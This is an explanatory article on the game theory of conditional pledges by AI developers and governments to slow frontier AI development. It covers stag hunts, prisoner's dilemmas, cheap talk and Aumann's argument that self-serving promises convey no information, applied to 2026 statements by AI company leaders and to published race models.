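# Credibility of conditional restraint pledges between AI developers and states

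## What a conditional pledge to slow down is, and the games used to analyse it

A conditional restraint pledge is a statement by an AI developer or a government that it will slow or limit its AI development if named rivals do the same. Heads of AI companies made several statements of roughly this kind in the autumn of 2026. These statements raise the old game theory question of whether a promise that requires no sacrifice to make should change what a competitor believes and does.

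One case dates from the second week of September 2026, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could slow its most advanced work, perhaps together with several other AI laboratories, some of which might not agree. Ghaffary and Metz reported the remarks for Bloomberg in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*, citing people who asked not to be named; OpenAI declined to comment. That Friday, an interviewer asked Altman why he did not meet the heads of three rival companies to come up with a plan. "I think that will happen," he answered, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. Oreskovic added that it was unclear whether a joint pause would mean stopping some work completely or only slowing it, and how anyone would monitor the parties. The next day, the heads of the biggest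 laboratories began to endorse a slower pace in public.

Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of these companies could have slowed down alone at any time. They say that competition between the companies, the White House's desire to keep its lead over China, and the stock-market flotations that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing all stand in the way. These obstacles explain why the companies pledged to slow down only "if others do".

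### Promises, pledges, calls and agreements

People in this debate often confuse four kinds of statement. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what each one implies if the rival keeps racing.

After an unconditional promise, nothing changes: the speaker still owes what it promised. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made such a promise on 12 September, when its chief executive Dario Amodei announced that it would give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. (He promised openness there, not slower work, but the form is unconditional. A rival that refuses to do likewise does not release Anthropic.)

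A conditional pledge releases the speaker if the rival races. Altman's remarks to staff resemble such a pledge, but they commit OpenAI to very little because he said only "could potentially" and gave no named rivals or condition. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reproduces the passage. His "if" does not make the pledge conditional in the relevant sense, because the condition concerns Anthropic's own beliefs and a rival cannot meet it by slowing down.

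A call for others to act does not commit the speaker to do anything, whatever a rival does. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, wrote that AI companies should be "coordinating to slow down future development as needed", and in late July more than 1,000 employees across the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow the pace, as Ghaffary and Metz report. Calls for legislation are in the same category.

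Under a binding agreement, a party that races breaks an obligation, and someone can penalise it. The accord that the laboratories signed at the White House on 29 September was instead a voluntary commitment to "self-police". Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), looking back in early December, found no new laws and no real enforcement.

A single document can contain several of the four. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes Amodei's September essay as combining the unconditional promise about evaluators with a call for companies in democratic countries to coordinate and a call for governments to seek agreement with China. A competitor that wants to know what Anthropic will do has to read each sentence of such a text separately.

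These statements use three industry terms. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it; "Progress will still seem fast," wrote Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to develop more powerful successors, which can then help develop the next ones. It matters for pledges because a developer that continues while its rival slows might gain a lead that keeps growing.

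### The payoffs

In the simplest model, two developers each choose whether to slow (hold development to a safer pace) or race (develop as fast as possible), without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below come from the game theorist Robert Aumann's chapter *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, retell his example as a story about two hunters, who can catch a stag only together but can each catch rabbits alone. Here, "slow" replaces hunting the stag and "race" replaces hunting rabbits. Each cell gives the payoff of the developer on the left, followed by its rival's.

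| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Developer races** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI, but one can interpret them. Mutual slowing is best for both developers (9) because it lowers the danger and leaves neither behind. A developer that slows alone loses its position and still lives with the danger (0). Racing gives a tolerable result either way, slightly better if the rival slows and no longer competes for the lead (8) than if it races too (7).

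A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither player gains by departing alone. If both slow, a developer that switches to racing drops from 9 to 8. If both race, one that switches to slowing drops from 7 to 0. Both of these outcomes are therefore stable, and the mixed outcomes are not: where one slows and the other races, each would do better by switching. Game theorists call a game of this shape a stag hunt. (There is also an equilibrium in which each player slows with probability 7/8, but it is a knife-edge, since any small shift in either player's expectations tips both towards one of the two stable outcomes.)

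So a developer's best action depends on what it expects. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival's slowing. Its expected payoffs are

- from slowing: 9*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 9*p*
- from racing: 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + *p*

Slowing is worthwhile if 9*p* ≥ 7 + *p*, that is, if 8*p* ≥ 7, or *p* ≥ 7/8, which is the threshold belief. The threshold is high because a developer that slows against a racing rival forgoes 7 points, while one that races against a slowing rival forgoes only 1. A developer therefore needs odds of at least seven to one that its rival will slow. If it has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts *p* at one half, it expects 4.5 points from slowing and 7.5 from racing. It races, although both developers would be better off if both slowed. Game theorists call mutual slowing payoff-dominant (better for both players than the other equilibrium) and mutual racing risk-dominant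 (safer for a player who is unsure of the other).

The threshold depends on the payoffs. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, ran Aumann's game with students. In one version, a player who cooperated alone received 5 instead of 0 on the scale used here, which lowers the threshold to 2/3.

Having more rivals makes slowing riskier. Altman's interviewer named three, the heads of Anthropic, SpaceX and Google DeepMind. Suppose that slowing yields 0 if any of the three races, that racing still yields 8 if all three slow and 7 otherwise, and that the three decide independently. For slowing to be worthwhile, the chance that all three slow must be at least 7/8, which requires a probability of about 96 per cent for each. Real rivals watch one another, so assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, but additional rivals still seem to increase the risk. Charness cites coordination experiments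 by Van Huyck and colleagues in which small fixed groups converged on the best outcome and large groups did not.

### Talk before the choice

Suppose one developer announces, before either acts, that it will slow down. Economists call such a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff, it binds nobody, and the receiver can't check it when it arrives. Cheap talk doesn't change the payoffs in the matrix, so it can matter only by changing the rival's *p*.

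Farrell and Rabin suggest that a listener test a statement of intention by asking what the speaker would gain from being believed. Three terms are based on this test.

A pledge is *self-committing* if the sender would want to keep it once the receiver believed it and acted on it. With Aumann's payoffs, a pledge to slow down is self-committing. If the rival believes the pledge, it will slow down too, and the sender then gets 9 by keeping the pledge and 8 by breaking it.

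A pledge is *self-signaling* if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when the sender intends to keep it. A pledge to slow is not self-signaling here, because a sender that has already decided to race gets 8 if the rival believes the pledge and slows, but only 7 if the rival disbelieves it and races.

A pledge is *self-serving*, in Charness's term, if the sender gains when the rival believes it, whether or not the sender means to keep it. In this matrix, being believed raises the sender's payoff from 0 to 9 if it will slow and from 7 to 8 if it will race.

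*Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* states the self-signaling test more formally. The test supposes that a player has to take a particular action, and asks whether it would prefer its opponent to play the best reply to that action or the best reply to a different one. A developer that had to race would prefer its opponent to play the best reply to slowing, so it has a reason to deceive. Theorists disagree about how much failing this test matters. According to Lo's summary in *Language and Coordination Games* (2007), Joseph Farrell held that listeners should believe a self-committing statement, while Aumann required it to be self-signaling as well.

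Speakers also make claims about themselves, as well as their plans. A player's *type* is its private characteristics, such as how much it values winning or how dangerous it thinks racing is. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in a job that did not suit her, she can tell the employer how able she is and be believed. If she wants the demanding job regardless, the employer learns nothing from the same claim. She would then need a *costly signal*, an act that would not be worthwhile for a less able applicant to imitate. A developer would similarly need an act that would not be worthwhile for a player who means to race.

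### When talk cannot help

A variant of the matrix changes only the payoff from racing against a slowing rival, which rises from 8 to 10, perhaps because recursive self-improvement turns a short lead into a lasting one.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 9, 9 | 0, 10 |
| **Developer races** | 10, 0 | 7, 7 |

Racing now has the higher payoff whether the rival slows (10 rather than 9) or races (7 rather than 0), which makes it a *dominant* action. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium even though both developers prefer mutual slowing, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold calculation also shows that slowing is never the best choice, because it would require 9*p* ≥ 10*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 7/6, and no probability exceeds 1. The game changes to this form when the payoff from racing alone passes 9, the payoff from mutual slowing.

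In the prisoner's dilemma, a pledge to slow is not self-committing, because the sender would break it if the rival believed it. Belief would not change the rival's choice either, since a rival certain that the sender will slow still does better by racing. Farrell and Rabin conclude that the players cannot reach cooperation by talking. As a control, Charness ran a prisoner's dilemma in which one player of each pair first sent a written statement of intent. Senders announced the cooperative action in 79 per cent of cases, but after doing so only about one in ten of them took it, as did about one in ten receivers.

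That result holds only if the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Rabin caution in a footnote that real players may be able to change the game, for instance with a believable threat, and that people who face the dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if they wanted to cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them. Cheap talk still doesn't work where racing is the dominant strategy, but both cautions are reasons not to infer the game from monetary payoffs alone.

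### What makes a pledge credible

Even in the stag hunt, a rival could ignore every announcement. The sender would then have no reason to make its announcements informative, and if they are uninformative, the rival is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and one always exists. Farrell and Rabin regard it as a poor description of people who share a language. They argue that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

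A credible pledge must therefore raise a rational rival's belief that the speaker will slow down, and raise it enough to change what the rival does. Under Aumann's payoffs, a pledge that raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 is useless because the rival keeps racing, whereas one that raises *p* from 0.85 to 0.9 leads the rival to slow down, even though it is much less informative.

Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) shows how strong the evidence from a pledge must be. Suppose the sender has already decided whether to slow or race, and its rival thinks the two are equally likely. To raise the rival's probability that the sender will slow to 7/8, a developer that will slow must be at least seven times as likely to make the pledge as one that will race. If the rival starts at *p* = 3/4, a ratio of 7 to 3 is enough.

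## When slowing down is the best reply to a rival that slows down

A pledge to slow down is self-committing in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, so anyone who hears one has to work out which game the sender is in. Aumann's payoffs can't help with this because choosing them already fixes the game. A more useful model derives the payoffs from the value of winning and the risk of a catastrophe, which developers and governments actually argue about.

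### A model with a risk of catastrophe

The numbers in this model are purely illustrative. Two equally capable developers compete for a prize worth 100. If a catastrophe happens, neither gets the prize and each loses 100, whichever of them caused it. At equal pace each has an even chance of winning, while a developer that races against a slow rival wins with probability 0.8. If *r* is the risk of catastrophe, a developer expects

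(1 − *r*) × (its chance of winning) × 100 − *r* × 100

When both slow, *r* is 5 per cent and each side expects a payoff of 0.95 × 50 − 5 = 42.5. The other payoffs depend on how dangerous racing is.

| Risk with one racer | Risk with two racers | Both slow | Race against a slow rival | Both race | Slow against a racing rival | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 42.5 | 35 | −2.5 | −10 | Stag hunt |
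| 15% | 25% | 42.5 | 53 | 12.5 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | 35% | 42.5 | 53 | −2.5 | 2 | Chicken |

If the risk is 25 per cent when one developer races and 35 per cent when both do, a developer whose rival slows gets a payoff of 42.5 by slowing too and 35 by racing. Racing would improve its odds of winning, but the extra 20 percentage points of risk would outweigh that gain. If the rival races, racing is better than slowing (−2.5 against −10). This is a stag hunt, in which slowing is the better choice when the developer believes its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to slow.

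Take ten points off both risks and racing pays better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

With risks of 15 and 35 per cent the game is *chicken*, in which each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Racing is the best reply to a slow rival (53 against 42.5), but slowing is the best reply to a racing one (2 against −2.5), because a second racer makes the situation much more dangerous. A conditional pledge fails here too, since the sender would race as soon as the rival slowed. An unconditional promise to slow would be worth keeping, but it would encourage the rival to race. A developer gains more by convincing its rival that it will race whatever the rival does.

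The type of game depends on how much danger the first and second racers each add. With these prizes and odds, slowing down is the better reply to a slow rival once a single racer would push the risk above about 21 per cent. If a second racer then adds only a little more, the game is a stag hunt. If the second racer adds a lot (in the first case, enough to take the risk above 40 per cent), slowing is best whatever the rival does, and nobody needs a pledge.

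*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate on safety, and they correspond closely to the model. Four are payoffs: a large shared gain when everyone cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that exploits the others' cooperation, and a large shared loss when nobody cooperates. The fifth is trust, the probability each company assigns to the others cooperating. In the stag hunt above, halving the loss from slowing alone, from −10 to −5, lowers the threshold belief from 1/2 to 1/4. But of the five, only a larger gain from mutual slowing or a smaller gain from racing alone can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

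### What the published models assume

The oldest of the well-known models gives pledges little role. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 in a disaster, where *e* measures enmity.

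Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, its own included. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The same cut costs the team *ε*/*n*, the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives an equilibrium safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that comes out above 1. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams end up with a 50 per cent chance of disaster and five teams with 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely. (Knowing more about capabilities makes things worse than in this case.)

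Every team's expected payoff in this equilibrium rises with the common safety level, so all of them would prefer full precautions, yet each has a reason to cut its own a little. The model therefore resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements that would move the teams away from the equilibrium, but each party would be tempted to break such an agreement. These incentives follow largely from the payoffs: a team never loses more in a disaster than the value of the prize, and at full enmity a disaster is no worse for it than a rival's success.

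Later models allow a catastrophe to be worse than that. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.) The first country to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. A country that accelerates against a baseline rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from better odds and loses *c*.

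The game is a prisoner's dilemma, as the report's title has it, only if the gain from accelerating alone exceeds the danger, *c*. If *c* is larger, it is a stag hunt. Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a lone accelerator comes first 80 per cent of the time. Accelerating alone then gains a country 24, so the game is a stag hunt only if *c* is more than 24 for each country. Abraham and colleagues regard chicken as unrealistic, but this depends on their assumption that one accelerating country creates all of the danger. They concede in their list of limitations that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one, which produces chicken in the table above.

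*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, uses a similar set-up. If neither side builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything), nothing happens. A side that builds alone always wins, but it may lose control of its AI. If losing control is *k* times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the probability of losing control passes 1/(1 + *k*). The threshold is 50 per cent if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

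The post concludes that an agreement is feasible, in the game-theoretic sense, over most of this range. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium in a stag hunt, but each side should slow down only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Close to the crossover, a slight doubt can be enough to prevent restraint. In the post's model with *k* = 9, a side that puts the risk at 11 per cent should hold back only if it is about 90 per cent sure that its rival will. At a risk of 20 per cent, it needs to be only 44 per cent sure.

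*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models when a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys, while a winner that paused has no chance of causing one. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. The result also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much worse losing is than winning, and how uncertain the path to superintelligence is.

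For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty, the paper's formulas give roughly these results:

- If *C* is below 1.6, a state races whatever its rival does.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the two states are in a stag hunt.
- If *C* is above 8.9, a state pauses whatever its rival does.

If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the uncertainty is doubled instead, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then adds less to the chance of winning.

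Mutual restraint is harder to reach when the rivals are unequal. If the leading state would win nine times out of ten at equal pace, it pauses whatever its rival does once *C* reaches about 1, because it will probably win anyway. The state behind it keeps racing, even if the leader has paused, until *C* reaches about 3.7. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it. A conditional pledge from the laggard is therefore not credible in this range, though the leader might honestly make the same pledge.

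If the catastrophe is human extinction, the requirement that it be 1.6 times as bad as victory is good seems easy to meet. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that pausing removes all the danger, and Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also describes a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, but reaches it by a different argument. It starts from the premises of people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. On these premises, a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was finished. Capabilities would have to grow very fast to give such an advantage, and the developer is most likely to lose control of them when they grow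 that fast. The few people in charge of the system could also overpower their own democracy. The paper concludes that the United States and China would each prefer not to build superintelligence if they believed that the other would not.

They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. (The printed matrix fits their text only if one reads the second state's payoff first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Their prose example is much less encouraging. The United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would do the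 same.

Katzke and Futerman also claim that any non-negligible probability of these dangers makes both states prefer restraint. That can't be right in general, since a lone racer in the prisoner's dilemma above runs a 15 per cent risk and still prefers to race. Their argument depends on their assumption about motives. A state that only wants to be safe has nothing to gain by winning against a rival that isn't building, but a state that wants to dominate has something to gain.

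### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Many people who follow the race think it is a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the American laboratories, because everyone might be safer slowing together but any laboratory or country that slows alone risks defeat. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, writes that the companies see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

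Slowing down alone is a bad outcome in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. The games differ in what a company would do if it knew that its rivals had slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma it would still race, while in a stag hunt it would slow down too. A company's wish for assurance that its rivals will slow down therefore fits a stag hunt better.

The stronger arguments address that question. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two at length. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a few months' lead could become permanent, which would make any arms control agreement on superintelligence extremely unstable. If he is right, the game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. But he also points to each side's fear that the other will act on the incentive to seize such a lead, and that fear is enough to cause a race in a stag hunt too.

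Hunter Ash, a critic of the comparison with nuclear weapons, argues that a country can build a bomb without using it, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A state that held back therefore couldn't retaliate against one that had secretly built a superintelligence it could control tolerably well. He infers that restraint makes no sense unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent. The post replies that this figure assumes doom is only about as bad as winning is good. That reply is correct about the type of game, but the possibility of secret development still gives a state a reason to doubt its rival, even where both would prefer mutual restraint.

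One commenter on the post questions the ratio. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. For that person, *k* could be small, and the game could be a prisoner's dilemma even at fairly high levels of risk.

Scholars don't agree about ordinary arms races either. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote about the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself tend to threaten others. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites this work as describing a case in which each state has an incentive to arm whatever the others do. Katzke and Futerman cite Jervis for the trust dilemma, in which a state's incentive to arm depends on what the others do.

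### Companies and states

A company and a state can face the same technical risks and still be in different games, because they count different losses. Askell and colleagues note that companies tend to underinvest in preventing harm to people who aren't their customers, because they don't bear that loss. Suppose a company in the stag hunt above counts only half of the catastrophe, a loss of 50 instead of 100. Slowing together is then worth 45 to the company and racing against a slow rival is worth 47.5, so it does better by racing even when its rival slows down, and is in a prisoner's dilemma.

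Revenue may also give companies a reason to race. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive after any round and each side meanwhile earns returns on its progress. Mutual restraint is easier to sustain if those who hold back earn more in the meantime than a lone racer would. For companies the opposite seems more likely, because a lone racer would sell the better product. Askell and colleagues say that the race may have no end, so companies would have to keep competing to stay ahead. They also say that the advantage of being first may be weak or absent, since a follower can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

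Martin puts the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic in their planned stock market listings at more than a trillion dollars each, and notes that AI shares fell in the week after the heads of the leading companies endorsed a slower pace. They had endorsed slowing together, so investors may have expected even a joint slowdown to cost them money, though the fall is weak evidence of this because share prices move for many reasons. In the stag hunt above, a loss of more than 7.5 from mutual slowing would make racing the dominant action.

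Staff may, however, give a company a reason not to race alone. Askell and colleagues, who were at OpenAI when they wrote, say that employees of technology companies care a great deal about the social effects of what they build. A company that raced while its rivals held back might therefore lose researchers to them, but it might also attract researchers who want to work at the frontier. The petition that employees signed in July doesn't settle which effect is larger, because the signatories asked governments for a framework and, as Axios reports, accepted that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one laboratory from slowing alone.

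States care less about revenue and more about who will be able to coerce whom. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect an intense arms race if it is even possible that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest. How much this fear matters depends on whether both sides would stop or only slow down. In the LessWrong post's model, how bad losing is doesn't affect whether the game is a stag hunt, because nobody loses if neither side builds. If both sides only slow down, somebody still wins in the end. In the illustrative stag hunt, a side that loses to its rival only misses the prize. If losing also lowers its payoff by more than about 23 points, for example because the winner can dictate terms, it is better off racing even against a rival that slows. A state that fears domination might therefore honestly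 promise to stop if its rival stops, but have no reason to keep a promise to slow down if its rival slows down.

Fear of domination can block restraint even when each state would stop if it were sure the other would. In the post's model, with a 20 per cent risk and *k* = 9, if losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence a state needs that its rival will stop rises from 44 to 62 per cent.

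### Players who see different games

These calculations use the risks as the players see them, and heads of AI companies have described the danger quite differently. Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, have put the probability of doom at 10 per cent or more, according to the LessWrong post, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it probably non-negligible. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the post's game changes type at exactly 10 per cent, so we can't tell from these statements whether the four are in the same game.

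An overall probability of doom is also the wrong number to ask for. What matters is how much slowing would reduce it. A developer that puts the risk at 25 per cent whatever anyone does expects 12.5 from mutual slowing, 12.5 from a mutual race and 35 from racing alone. It is as alarmed as the players in the stag hunt and has no reason to slow down. Much of the evidence that Roussel and colleagues offer for a growing chance of a moratorium has this weakness. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause with its 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought that AI threatened humanity, and the founding of government safety institutes. These show rising concern, though not that governments expect a pause to remove the danger or rank it above falling behind. (Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised that letter.)

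Official US language has often emphasised winning. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project-scale programme to reach AGI first. They think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American leaders may be preparing for a prisoner's dilemma when China would have slowed down with them. Miscalculation is easy because AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, and the two governments can reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

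Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and benefits alike, and they list differing perceptions as a limitation of their model. The illustrative model shows what can happen when perceptions differ. Suppose that one developer puts the risks at 25 and 35 per cent, and the other at 15 and 25. The first is in a stag hunt and would willingly keep a pledge to slow if its rival slowed. The second is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever the first says. If the first understands this, it races too, because racing gives it −2.5 and slowing alone gives it −10. Both then race, even though the first developer's pledge was sincere and its rival may have believed it.

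## Why a promise to slow down may reveal nothing about the sender

Suppose that both developers are in a stag hunt and both know it, so that neither has a reason to break a promise its rival believes. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* that the promise still tells the rival nothing. With his payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a developer means to slow or to race, it does better if its rival slows (9 against 0 if it slows, 8 against 7 if it races).
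2. The rival will slow only if it is confident that the developer will. Both kinds of developer therefore want to inspire that confidence, and both promise to slow.
3. The rival can work this out. Since either kind of developer would make the promise, hearing it doesn't help the rival tell which kind it faces, and its *p* stays where it was.

If *p* was below 7/8, the rival races, and a developer that foresees this races too. The promise is self-committing but also self-serving, so the rival has no reason to believe it. The same is true when both sides make promises. Charness quotes Aumann as saying that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

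John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how players choose between equilibria gave priority to the one that is better for everybody. In 1995 Harsanyi wrote that Aumann's argument had convinced him to use risk dominance alone, which in this case selects the equilibrium in which both sides race.

### Changing the 8 to a 6

For a developer that will race, the first step depends only on comparing 8 with 7. Suppose racing against a slow rival has a payoff of 6 instead of 8.

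| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 9, 9 | 0, 6 |
| **Developer races** | 6, 0 | 7, 7 |

This is still a stag hunt, because slowing is the best reply to a slow rival (9 against 6) and racing is the best reply to a racing one (7 against 0). But a developer that will race now gets 6 if its rival slows and 7 if its rival races. It would rather have the rival race, so it has no reason to promise restraint. Only a developer that will slow wants the rival to believe the promise, which makes the promise self-signaling. (The threshold belief also falls, from 7/8 to 7/10, because a developer now gives up 3 points instead of 1 by racing against a slow rival.)

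Applying the test to AI means asking whether a developer or state that has decided to race would prefer its rivals to slow down or to race.

### What a racer gains when its rivals slow down

The most obvious gain for a company whose rival slows down is market share. If the rival delays its next model, some of its customers will move to a company with a better product, and those that rebuild their software around the new supplier may not return. A rival that postpones large training runs may also need fewer of the scarce chips both companies want, although this gain disappears if the rival stockpiles them. The effect on staff is less clear because researchers might move to either company.

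For a state, the main gain is a strategic lead. If it keeps racing while its rival slows down, it has a better chance of getting far enough ahead to coerce that rival, particularly if recursive self-improvement widens the lead.

A racer also benefits from the lower risk of catastrophe when others hold back. In the illustrative stag hunt with a prize of 100, a developer that races expects 35 if its rival slows and −2.5 if its rival races too, so it gains 37.5 points from the rival's restraint. About half of this gain (19.5) comes from better odds of winning and the rest (18) from the lower risk. In Aumann's matrix, a racer gains only 1 point from its rival's restraint. The danger that gives a cautious developer its reason to slow down also gives a reckless one a reason to want everyone else to slow down.

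### Why a racer might prefer its rivals to race

A company that plans to race might prefer that its rivals race too, because the public may then blame the whole industry if an AI system causes serious harm, whereas a lone racer would take the blame itself. This matters mainly for accidents that the company survives, and only if outsiders can see that it was racing alone. Sharing the blame would also have to be worth more to the company than the extra customers and better chance of winning that come from racing alone, which seems unlikely if it has already accepted the risks of racing.

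A company might also prefer its rivals to race visibly if it wants a law to slow everybody down, because a voluntary slowdown could make legislation look unnecessary. But the law would bind that company too, so this reason appeals to a developer that would like to slow down under a common rule, not to the kind a rival worries about, which wants to race while others hold back.

A company that is behind may also want the leader to keep going so that it can copy the leader's methods. It gains only if it can copy faster than the leader pulls ahead.

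The most serious reason a racing state might want its rival to race too is fear of preventive action. If the state raced alone, its rival might sabotage or attack the project before it produced a decisive advantage. A rival with its own competitive project might feel less desperate. Suppose an attack would be as bad for the racing state as a catastrophe (−100) and could happen only if it raced alone. In the illustrative stag hunt, the state would then prefer its rival to race if it put the chance of an attack above about 28 per cent. An estimate that high isn't absurd when both sides expect the project to decide who dominates whom. But the rival can respond only to a race it detects, so a state that expects to hide its work still wants the rival to slow down.

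Of these reasons, only the fear of preventive action looks large enough to reverse the preference, and only for states that expect their rivals to find out. Between companies, a bare promise to slow down is self-serving, by a wider margin than in Aumann's example. Penalizing a developer only if it races while its rival slows down could have the same effect as changing the 8 in that example to a 6. Similarly, Farrell and Rabin say in a footnote about cartels that an invitation to collude becomes self-signaling if the punishment for cheating leaves the cheat sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never colluded.

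### Speaking before deciding

Aumann's argument concerns a player who has already decided what to do. Joseph Farrell replied in 1988, in a passage Charness quotes, that the argument is compelling if a player chooses its move before its message, but matters are less clear if the message comes first.

Suppose an undecided developer promises to slow down. If it expects its rival to believe the promise, it will want to keep it, which makes the promise self-committing. The developer had no earlier intention to conceal, and making the promise has given it a reason to slow down. A rival that follows this reasoning has some reason to believe the promise. But the developer will slow down only if it is at least 7/8 sure that the rival will slow down in response. Otherwise it will race, and the rival would have been right to doubt the promise. Charness says that Aumann's view and the opposing view are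 both internally consistent.

Farrell and Rabin accept that the promise isn't self-signaling but suspect that talk would still help a good deal in getting both hunters to choose the stag. They compare the promise to a firm telling its only competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." A firm profits when its competitor cuts output, whatever the firm itself plans to do, so the offer is as self-serving as a promise to slow down. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and there would be little reason for this if self-serving talk never worked. Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support the law.

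Schlag and Vida (2020), in *Believing When Credible*, turn Farrell's distinction into a formal result using Aumann's exact payoffs. They assume that a listener believes the speaker whenever every message the speaker might have sent could be true. Before the choice, a developer can say that its next message will be either "I will slow" or "I will race." If the rival believed that message, it would make the same choice, and the developer would then do best to do what it had said. Either message can therefore be true, so the rival believes whichever one it hears, and the developer announces that it will slow.

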